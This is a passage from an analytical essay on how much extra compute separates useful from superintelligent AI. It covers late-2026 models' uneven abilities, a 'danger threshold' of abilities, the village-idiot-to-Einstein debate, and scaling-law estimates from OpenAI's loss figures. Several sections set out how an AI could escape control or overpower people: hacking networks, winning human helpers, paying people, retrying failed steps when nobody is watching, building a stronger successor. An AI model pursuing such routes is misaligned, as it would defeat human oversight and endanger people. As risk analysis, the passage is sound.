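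Companies have nevertheless made a lot of progress since Grace wrote. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a practice computer network on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking. Its designers followed normal security procedures and did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model had to find and exploit a route by itself, and both of the OpenAI models in the title succeeded. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance. Even so, limited generality and limited autonomy now offer little protection for the leading general models. Most of the remaining protection has to come from the limits of their intelligence, which are very uneven.

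### The uneven systems of late 2026

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A human who had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone would be one of the most famous mathematicians alive. Yet models of the same period struggle to tell a good research proposal from a bad one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, argued over their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the difference was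 large. The team estimated that a human researcher would pick the better-rated proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

With 92 pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so a score near 50% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The proposal counted as correct was the one researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions.

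Other tests of research skill have had the opposite result. In Sherburn's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts using less than half of their experimental compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce measurable faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. In both cases the AI could try something, see the result and try again, whereas on TASTE it had to judge an idea from its description.

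That difference probably explains much of the unevenness. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or an attempt to break into a network has worked, so developers can train a model on these tasks with automatic marking. Judgements about unfinished research are much harder to mark.

AI models also struggle with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

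Such a system is not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which includes wisdom and social intuition. Yudkowsky's scale fits better because it rates each domain separately. The best AI may be strongly superhuman in parts of mathematics (although Claude had a human collaborator on the Riemann hypothesis) but at or below the level of a competent person in several other fields.

The system still counts as useful but limited, but that phrase misleadingly suggests that its makers have kept its abilities modest in every area. A laboratory that had wanted only a competent mathematical assistant would have far exceeded its goal in mathematics, while the assistant would still be worse than an ordinary employee at other work.

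### Danger below S

A system could be dangerous without being better than people at everything. Skill at hacking could let it take over computers, persuasion could win it human helpers, and AI research could let it build a stronger successor. If those abilities were enough, the system could be dangerous even if it fell short of an ordinary office worker in other ways. Grace also reports the worry that minds only slightly more capable than ours may be able to come up with some highly destructive ideas.

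The danger threshold (D) is the smallest amount of a resource at which a system could do catastrophic harm that people could not stop. Several different combinations of abilities might be enough for that. D is the point at which a system first has every ability in any one of those combinations.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI becomes dangerously good at hacking at 10^27 operations, at AI research at 10^28 and at persuasion at 10^29, and that it masters the last field needed for superintelligence at 10^31. If hacking and AI research together are enough to cause a disaster, D is 10^28, a thousand times lower than S. If persuasion is needed as well, D is 10^29. Discovering another route to disaster can only lower D, while learning that a known route requires a further ability can only raise it. Much of the disagreement about how close the danger is comes from people expecting different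 kinds of discovery.

Developers already track more than one threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement against separate thresholds. Progress towards them can differ considerably. In OpenAI's tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one benchmark and 42.4% on a harder one, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for the previous model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with no distinct step up.

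Separate thresholds only help with dangers somebody has thought to list. In early December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Responding to this in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI will acquire abilities that people had not considered in advance.

### What missing abilities could hold back

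Grace counters that most human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation among many people, rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on the staff. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human should therefore contribute a great deal to some projects without outdoing whole societies. It would also need things that people can withhold, such as money, legal rights and trust.

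Gaps in ability matter because a long plan can fail at its weakest step. If a plan has twenty steps and a system has an independent 90% chance of completing each one, the whole plan succeeds about 12% of the time. A system that can break into a bank but misreads what people want might give itself away early, while its developers still have time to act.

In a footnote, Grace mentions an exception that now looks important. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability won't help, so the first AI to solve a ten surpasses all of humanity at that task while being only slightly better than the best human. The Riemann hypothesis was arguably such a problem. Whether a strong but uneven AI could overpower people depends on whether that is more like proving a theorem, where one exceptional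 mind can be decisive, or the Manhattan Project, which needed many people. Seizing and keeping control of a society seems closer to the Manhattan Project, though finding one disastrous flaw in the software that everybody uses seems closer to proving a theorem.

There are also ways around a missing ability. A criminal can supply the judgement that a model lacks and leave the hacking to the model. An autonomous system might pay people for help, or use other AI services of the kind Drexler describes. A system can also retry failed steps when failure has little consequence and nobody is watching, so the 12% figure is too low for many computer tasks.

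Developers also can't count on a system continuing to lack an ability. Mowshowitz records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model nice to work with, and promised to give this priority in coming releases. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could match human researchers on their test. Better judgement is worth a lot of money, so companies will keep trying to supply it. If judgement was the last ability a system needed to become dangerous, the improvement that made the product pleasant to use would also make it dangerous. Developers might have only one training run in which to notice that ability, after having years to notice the others.

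### Several lines instead of one

A weaker version of premise 1 still holds. Adding resources improves many abilities at once, though at different rates, and developers of general models can only partly control which ones improve. That is enough to make an accident possible, because a developer trying to improve one ability may push another over a line. For instance, training a model to find and fix software faults also teaches it a lot about how to exploit them.

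Replacing one line with several affects the other premises too. The gap between U and S is probably wider than assumed, since AI doesn't reach S until it has crossed the line in the slowest field. But safety depends on the gap between U and D, which is narrower. D is also harder to locate than a single threshold, because a developer has to know when each ability will arrive and which combinations are dangerous.

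The risk depends heavily on how the lines combine. In the earlier example, a developer with a margin of two standard deviations had a 2.3% chance of crossing S. Suppose there are five lines instead, each two standard deviations above the target, and the errors are independent. If crossing any one of them would be disastrous, the chance of disaster rises to about 11%. If disaster requires crossing all five, it falls to a few in a billion.

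The errors would not be independent, because a training method that works better than expected is likely to raise several abilities at once. If all five always moved together, the chance would be 2.3% in both cases. A strong link between abilities therefore makes accidents less likely where one ability is enough to cause a disaster, as it might be when a criminal uses a model for hacking, and more likely where an AI would need a whole set of abilities to escape control. Since models that improve on one benchmark tend to improve on others, a developer worried about losing control can take some comfort from the uneven abilities of present systems, but far less than a chance of a few in a billion would justify.

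## What differences between human minds show

The first people to defend premise 2, that S/U is small, did so before any useful general AI existed, so they had to base their argument on human brains. People differ enormously in what they can achieve, yet their brains are nearly alike. If such a small difference in brains separates an ordinary person from a genius, a small addition to a machine might improve its abilities just as much.

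### The village idiot and Einstein

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case with a chart, which he describes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It is a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein almost touch, although he writes that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from one to the other. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have had a few minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks. A chimpanzee is so unlike either man that it could not tell which was the genius.

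The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right of the village idiot. The chart has no unit, so he and Yudkowsky could both be right. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the essay, Anna Salamon proposed two units. One is the effort needed to design the mind. Chimpanzees and humans must be much further apart on that scale than any two humans are, because the genetic differences between the species took far longer to evolve. The other is what the mind can accomplish, such as inventing technology, and it is less obvious that the same is true on that scale. Yudkowsky agreed that the scales are different but doubted that the two charts would look as different as the commenters thought.

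Overshoot depends on a third scale, the amount of resources a mind uses. Brain size is a crude proxy for this, and by that measure people differ very little. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a factor of about 1.4. If AI worked the same way, a developer could take a system from village idiot to Einstein with less than 50% more compute. Since brain size is only a weak guide to ability, the developer might need no more compute at all.

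### The chimpanzee comparison

Humans differ much more in ability from chimpanzees than from one another, but the physical difference between the two species' brains is still modest. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, and is three times the size of a great ape's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. The ratio of neurons is similar. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports about 86 billion in a human and an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee. The ratio is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a human average of 16 billion neurons and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for chimpanzees.

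A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, and a factor of two is about 0.3 orders. A large AI company can increase compute by either factor in a single training run. If more compute improved AI as much as more neurons seem to have improved ape intelligence, a developer could go from a system no smarter than a chimpanzee to one at human level in a single step, and perhaps advance as far again in the next.

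Some of the neuroscience supports this comparison. The human brain has about as many neurons as you would expect in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to its size, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes research suggesting that our abilities may simply reflect the larger total. Small changes in gene regulation that prolonged growth before birth may have contributed to the extra size, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. But evolution also changed the brain's proportions. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has up to 1.2 times as large a share of the cortex's grey matter in humans as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, which is mostly connections, the ratio is 1.7.

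Neuron counts also vary too much among people to explain the difference on their own. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies that each found some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. In one, the counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion. That ratio is larger than the one between an average human and a chimpanzee, but nobody thinks the people with the fewest neurons had minds like a chimpanzee's.

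*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a different objection from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Natural selection never favored chimpanzees that were better at technology, science or passing on culture, because those skills did little to help them have offspring. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three. Once such skills began to help our ancestors have offspring, they could improve very quickly. AI companies try to make every model useful, so they should find the simple changes early, and usefulness should rise more steadily than it did in our ancestors.

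Christiano's reply mainly affects U. A system with the resources of a chimpanzee's brain, but designed for office work, might be worth buying long before anyone could build a human-level one. The distance from U to S would then be much larger than the distance from chimpanzees to humans.

The reply depends on developers not missing simple improvements for long, and they have missed some before. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. An idea found late may also have a larger effect, because more compute is available by then to exploit it. The post gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* agrees that this is the question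 to settle, and thinks simple changes to chimpanzees probably existed, since humans did evolve.

Culture may also have a threshold of its own. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and that the skill dies out at the first mistake. Then

average length of the chain of learners = 1/(1 − *p*).

The chain lasts for 10 learners on average at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. So if a species got steadily better at copying, the amount of culture it could build up would increase suddenly, even if natural selection had favoured culture all along.

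Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further than Christiano and attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. If culture was the main cause, language models have already had much of the benefit, because they learn from the writings of a whole civilisation during pretraining. There is therefore less reason to expect them to repeat the jump later.

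### How long machines took to cross the human range

Machines have already passed the best humans at several tasks, so researchers can measure how long they took to improve from the level of a poor player to that of a champion. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI progress, found that chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and that Go programs took about twenty-five years to cover most of the human range. Two later pages, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), extended both periods by following the programs from beginner level to superhuman play. AI Impacts (2020) added other tasks, including StarCraft, a strategy video game, and ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a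 photograph.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman (1957–2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman (before 1987–2017) | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Good amateur to world class (1952–1994) | About 40 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (a television quiz) | Lower champion to above the world champion | 2–3 years |
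| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Chess shows the pattern most clearly because its Elo ratings are comparable over long periods. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. AI Impacts puts the best program at about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. Programs moved through the human range gradually and kept improving beyond it, gaining roughly 430 points a decade up to the level of the best human and 470 a decade afterwards.

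The last two rows of the table look better for Yudkowsky, but they cover only part of the range. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range in *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least a decade. The starting point matters in Go as well. Alexander once found the chart convincing partly because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and one beat the champion Lee Sedol the following March. Trazzi and Yampolskiy drew their conclusion from the same final few months. Starting from beginner level, programs took more than thirty years to cross the range.

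The evidence from long crossings has a weakness too. A beginner at Go differs from a champion mostly in training, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing people who would differ however hard they studied. If everyone trained for years, the range between the worst and best players would be much narrower, and programs would have crossed it faster. AI Impacts accepts that, for this reason, general intelligence may behave differently from board games.

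People also vary widely in their performance on tasks where everyone has had some training. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Those figures suggest that Hofstadter was right about the distance in ability. But the best and worst researchers had brains of about the same size, so crossing that distance may not take many more resources.

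### The mutation argument

Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks it is a mistake to infer anything about AI from the similarity of human brains. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the smartest people may not have a better design than anyone else. They may just be better copies of the same design. The argument has four steps:

1. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which affect the brain.
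2. Natural selection removes these mutations, but slowly, because people who carry them have only slightly fewer surviving children.
3. The population settles at the point where selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones appear. Everyone therefore carries some.
4. Some people carry more of them than others, or worse ones, so people with the same basic design differ in ability.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this could produce the variation we see. Suppose each child has one new mutation that affects the brain, and each such mutation reduces the number of surviving children by 1%. If people carry *L* of these mutations on average, selection removes 0.01 × *L* per person in each generation. The average is stable when this equals the one new mutation, so *L* is 100. If the mutations are distributed at random, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, which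 is 10. If each mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points, IQ scores will have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they do in reality.

The calculation uses the rate of mutation, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, but not the difficulty of designing a better brain. So the range from village idiot to Einstein would be the same whether an engineer would need a week or a thousand years to make the next improvement in design.

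Grace compares this to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If an enthusiast builds a car from scratch that matches the slowest one, it is still far from being very fast. The slow rocket car has a broken fuel tank and needs an afternoon's repairs, while the home-made car needs most of the work of inventing a rocket car. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but nobody thought AI was about to overtake living humans when it passed the level of a dead one long ago.

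The similarity of brains could still be weak evidence for a small gap. Let *p* be the chance that mutations would produce wide variation no matter how hard it is to improve a mind. The probability of seeing that variation is then at least *p* if improvement is hard and at most 1 if it is easy, so seeing it multiplies the odds that improvement is easy by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.5, the odds at most double. Grace thinks *p* shouldn't be very low unless we learn more about why people differ.

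The mutation argument also limits what critics of the chart can infer from the large differences between people. It doesn't affect the crossing times in games, because those come from machines.

Alexander accepts that mutations cause a lot of human variation, but he thinks this doesn't explain why machines would spend so long between an average person and Einstein, when a mouse and an average person seem much further apart. One of his suggestions is that most people use their brains very inefficiently for tasks like chess. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked an expensive computer so that it only runs Minecraft. To get a calculator, the child has to build one out of blocks inside the game, where it runs at a few operations per second. Great chess players may have found a way to use more of their brains' underlying computing power.

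Alexander also considers that the human range may really be enormous. On an imaginary scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 to reach Einstein's. But evolution went from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in only a few million years, with about three times as much brain. He concludes that, if the range is this wide, intelligence may be very easy to increase beyond a certain point, just as the hydrogen bomb was hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

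Developers sometimes have a model that is far weaker than its design allows, perhaps because of a mistake in the training program. Since earlier work has already made the greater ability possible, correcting a few lines of code could cause a large and unexpected jump, much as the original chart suggests.

### The 2025 reassessment

In 2025 someone posted online that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, at least partly out of youthful idealism. He added that the period in question was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models of 2024. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had offered against him on the subject. AI had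 not reached Einstein's level in 2025, so the five years covered only part of the distance.

His reply started an argument about what the chart had claimed. Several people had always understood it to be about the vast space above Einstein, in which case slow progress from the village idiot to Einstein doesn't count against it. This persuaded one critic to withdraw the criticism, but Yudkowsky said there was no need. He had meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from one apparent level to the other.

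The 2008 essay describes the distance between brain designs and gives no dates, but other people supplied them. Alexander, for instance, took the chart to mean that AI might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. A participant in the 2025 discussion who had once worked at Yudkowsky's research institute had understood him to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky himself had talked about weeks or hours in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, but he was describing a sudden rise to far beyond human ability. That rise has not happened yet, and the slow progress of 2020 to 2025 doesn't rule it out.

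The participants offered three main explanations for the slow crossing.

The first explanation was that language models learn by imitating people. The internet contains a huge amount of ordinary human writing, so pretraining quickly brings a model to roughly that level. There is far less writing by geniuses, so further progress is slower and needs new research. If this is right, the human range might be narrow for a different kind of AI. A critic replied that growth in METR's time horizon had not slowed after GPT-4 and had, if anything, sped up.

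Later progress counts against the strongest version of this explanation. In 2026, Claude had no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Reinforcement learning had let models go beyond their examples wherever a computer could check the answers. Imitation may still explain the slow progress in fields where answers are hard to check, such as choosing between research proposals.

The second explanation was that knowledge can stand in for intelligence. A model that has read almost everything may do well on a problem because it knows many similar ones, even if it is rather slow-witted. Extra knowledge improves performance only gradually, so AI takes years to cross the range of human ability, although a small gain in intelligence might still have a large effect. This explanation is supported by the fact that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does, so a thousand games of Go will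 improve a person much more than a program.

That comparison is weak evidence, because programs can play against themselves so easily that researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games. Game-playing networks are also perhaps a hundredth the size of a language model, and larger networks learn more from each example. Another participant doubted that intelligence and knowledge are separate, since knowing how to solve many kinds of problem may be most of what intelligence is. Models' mathematical work in 2026 shows that they can at least combine what they know into something new, but not how many examples they needed to learn to do so.

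The third explanation was that the human range really is wide, and that people had underestimated the effort needed to cross it because human brains are so similar. This fits the crossing times in games and requires no special theory of language models. It explains less well why models have crossed the range at such different speeds in different fields. If AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it took little more than two years to go from there to proving the Riemann hypothesis with one human collaborator. Yet none of the models that Hong tested later in 2026 met the standard for an ordinary employee.

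Some defenders of the chart said it had never been fairly tested, because language models are not the kind of general intelligence Yudkowsky had in mind. They still expect a rapid crossing once such an AI exists. They may be right, but then nothing a language model does could confirm or refute the chart, and the chart would give little support to premise 2 as applied to the systems companies are building now.

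Companies trained several generations of models in those five years and could test each one before building the next. They could not have done so if the crossing had taken a day. The slow crossing is therefore good evidence against the most sudden kind of accident, at least while humans do most of the research.

### From years to resources

None of those dates gives the resource gap, because developers were adding compute and improving their methods throughout. One participant in the 2025 exchange took the chart to predict that the resources sufficient to train and run that year's best models would also be enough for a superintelligence, given better methods that humans could find. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train fits that prediction so far. But better methods count towards effective compute, and by that measure the gap may have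 been large.

Chess allows a rough estimate of both. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program on a Swedish rating list in 1984 scored 1631, a little above an average player, on a processor running at 4 MHz. By 2005 a program running at 1,200 MHz had passed the human champions. That 300-fold increase in clock speed, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, understates the growth in computing power because the newer chip did more work in each cycle.

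The programs also improved. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the progress in a later period to compute and the rest to better algorithms. If the same shares applied before 2005, and each order of magnitude of effective compute added the same number of rating points, going from average to superhuman play took an increase of about five to eight orders of magnitude in effective compute.

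The only estimate for Go is a rough guess by a participant in an earlier online discussion. Among people who have all trained hard, the best player might be ten stones (Go's unit of handicap) stronger than an unusually weak one. Doubling the size of a network like that of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's Go and chess program, might add one stone. The gap between the two players would then correspond to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in network size.

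These figures are far larger than the factor of 1.4 between human brains or the factor of three between humans and chimpanzees. They are also closer to a developer's situation, because a laboratory improves its systems as the chess programmers did, by adding compute and finding better methods, whereas human brains are all products of the same evolutionary process. The main doubt is whether chess represents general ability. If it does, a developer whose system matched an average person would need several tenfold increases in effective compute to pass the best humans, instead of less than one.

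## How much more resource separates weaker from stronger models

Chess programs needed roughly five to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from average to superhuman play, but a chess program has only one skill. Language models allow a more direct test of premise 2. Researchers have found that a base model's pretraining loss falls predictably as the effective compute used to train it increases, so we can estimate from two models' losses how much more effective compute the better one took.

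### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. A common form is

L = E + kC^(−a),

where L is the pretraining loss, C is effective compute, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Some text is simply unpredictable. For a file of fair coin flips, a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 0.69 per flip (the natural logarithm of 2), and no amount of compute could reduce it.

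The rest of the loss, L − E, falls by the same proportion each time compute grows by the same factor. If *a* is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of it, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Halving L − E would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes with different amounts of text and compute. Loss fell along a power law, the kC^(−a) part of the formula, and some of the trends continued across more than seven orders of magnitude. When they used compute most efficiently, *a* was about 0.05. Their formula had no E, although they expected the curve to flatten eventually.

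A developer can fit the formula to a few small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one. The forecast applies only to the method used in the small runs, because a new method can change *k* or *a*. Under the formula, loss also falls smoothly, with no sudden collapse at any amount of compute. Someone who expects a sudden jump in ability from more compute alone therefore has to argue that ability can change abruptly while loss changes gradually.

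### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on the fixed sample of company code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, and 0.91 for GPT-4. It had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to do groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

These differences are small for each token, but they add up over a passage. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers the model's perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which means its uncertainty is like a choice among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, the total error falls from 99 to 76, so the better model gives the whole passage a probability about ten billion times higher. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would raise that probability by another factor of about a thousand.

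OpenAI's progress was far from steady. Mowshowitz observes on the blog thezvi that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has a lower loss still.

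Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's staff think that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not comparable.

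Neither curve shows which abilities a model will have at each point. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's figures, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki knows more about OpenAI's models than any outsider, but 0.68 to 0.70 is still a forecast of abilities, which are much harder to predict than loss.

### Converting loss into compute

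Suppose that two models follow the same scaling law. Then the constant *k* cancels out, and the ratio of their effective compute is

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a),

where the second model is the better one. Pachocki gave the losses but not the compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with the number of training operations along the bottom, and with that chart researchers could estimate *a* and E for OpenAI's models. Without it, the best anyone outside can do is try some values.

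The table does this for three versions of the formula. The losses are Pachocki's, with 0.69 as the middle of his range, but the values of *a* and E are only illustrative.

| Change in loss | *a* = 0.05, E = 0 | *a* = 0.05, E = 0.4 | *a* = 0.084, E = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 5 times | 18 times | 6 times |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 37 times | 1,100 times | 64 times |
| 0.99 to 0.76 (both steps) | 200 times | 20,000 times | 360 times |
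| 0.76 to 0.69 | 7 times | 75 times | 13 times |

With *a* = 0.05 and E = 0, the models that began to do groundbreaking mathematics took about 200 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 (2.3 orders of magnitude). With E = 0.4, they took about 20,000 times as much (4.3 orders of magnitude). Any amount of compute would fit the published losses perfectly, so the data are consistent with both estimates.

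OpenAI is probably much less uncertain than this. With E = 0, a 1% increase in compute reduces a loss of 0.99 by about 0.05%. With E = 0.4 and the same *a*, only 0.59 of the 0.99 can shrink, so the reduction is about 0.03%. A company with records of its own training runs would notice the difference. If it had measured a reduction of 0.05% and believed E was 0.4, it would have to raise *a* to about 0.084. The last column uses that value, which lowers the ratio from 20,000 to 360.

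But the company could still be badly wrong about the future. Nobody knows what loss a superintelligence built with current methods would have. If it were 0.5, the superintelligence would need about 4,300 times the effective compute of a model with a loss of 0.76 under the first version of the formula, and about four million times under the last, even though the two versions give nearly the same results for everything OpenAI has built so far. The value of E matters most as a model's loss approaches it, and a developer may not be able to measure E well until then.

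The past ratio is still evidence about premise 2. GPT-3.5 did useful work, and the models at 0.76 were not superintelligent, so S/U must be larger than the ratio between them. That ratio is 200 or more in every column. It could be smaller if *a* is larger (with *a* = 0.1 and E = 0, it is only 14), but a gap of at least two orders of magnitude seems likely. A laboratory that had wanted to stop between GPT-3.5 and the models at 0.76 would have had plenty of room. A laboratory at 0.76 today has already crossed that part of the gap, and would need only 7 to 75 times as much effective compute to reach the loss at which Pachocki expects the next important abilities.

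Independent estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough check on the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models.

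At those rates, better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 64 to 256 in four years, which is about how long OpenAI took to go from 0.99 to 0.76. That could explain most or all of a 200-fold increase without larger training runs. For a 20,000-fold increase, OpenAI would also have needed to multiply the number of operations by 80 to 300, which is a lot but possible over four years.

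However, algorithms don't have to improve at a steady rate. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company, which lacks the chips of a large laboratory, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese base model with publicly available weights, using about 50 times fewer operations. The run cost about $500,000 and used around half the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, which had a lower loss than any open-weight base model.

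If a laboratory with a model at a loss of 0.76 discovered a method 50 times as efficient as its own and repeated the same training run, the new model's loss would be between 0.62 and 0.70, depending on which of the three versions of the formula is used. That is in or below Pachocki's range, and the laboratory would not have bought any more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably found many of the same improvements already, so a jump this large is less likely there than at a company that is catching up. Magic compared its method only with those behind open-weight models.

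### Why loss fell so quickly in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the calculation. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

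The factor of seven is not very precise. Techkoll reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The second line covers less than a year, so one unusual model could change its slope a lot. Even a factor of four would be surprising, because a scaling law implies that loss should fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows at a constant rate.

The formula also gives the growth in effective compute that would produce a given fall in loss:

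yearly growth in ln C = yearly fall in loss ÷ (*a* × (L − E)).

With *a* = 0.05 and E = 0 again, the old rate implies that effective compute was growing about 1.6-fold a year at a loss of 0.9, and the new rate implies about 50-fold a year at a loss of 0.8. If E is 0.4 instead, the new rate implies about 2,400-fold a year, which is implausible enough to count heavily against that version of the formula. Raising *a* to 0.084 while keeping E at 0.4 lowers this to about 100-fold.

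The old growth rate is strangely low, since algorithms alone were thought to be improving three- or fourfold a year. A company can use a better method to train an equally good model more cheaply, instead of a better model at the same cost, and then the loss of its models hardly changes. If OpenAI did that for several years, it would have accumulated a large stock of improvements that it had not yet used at full scale.

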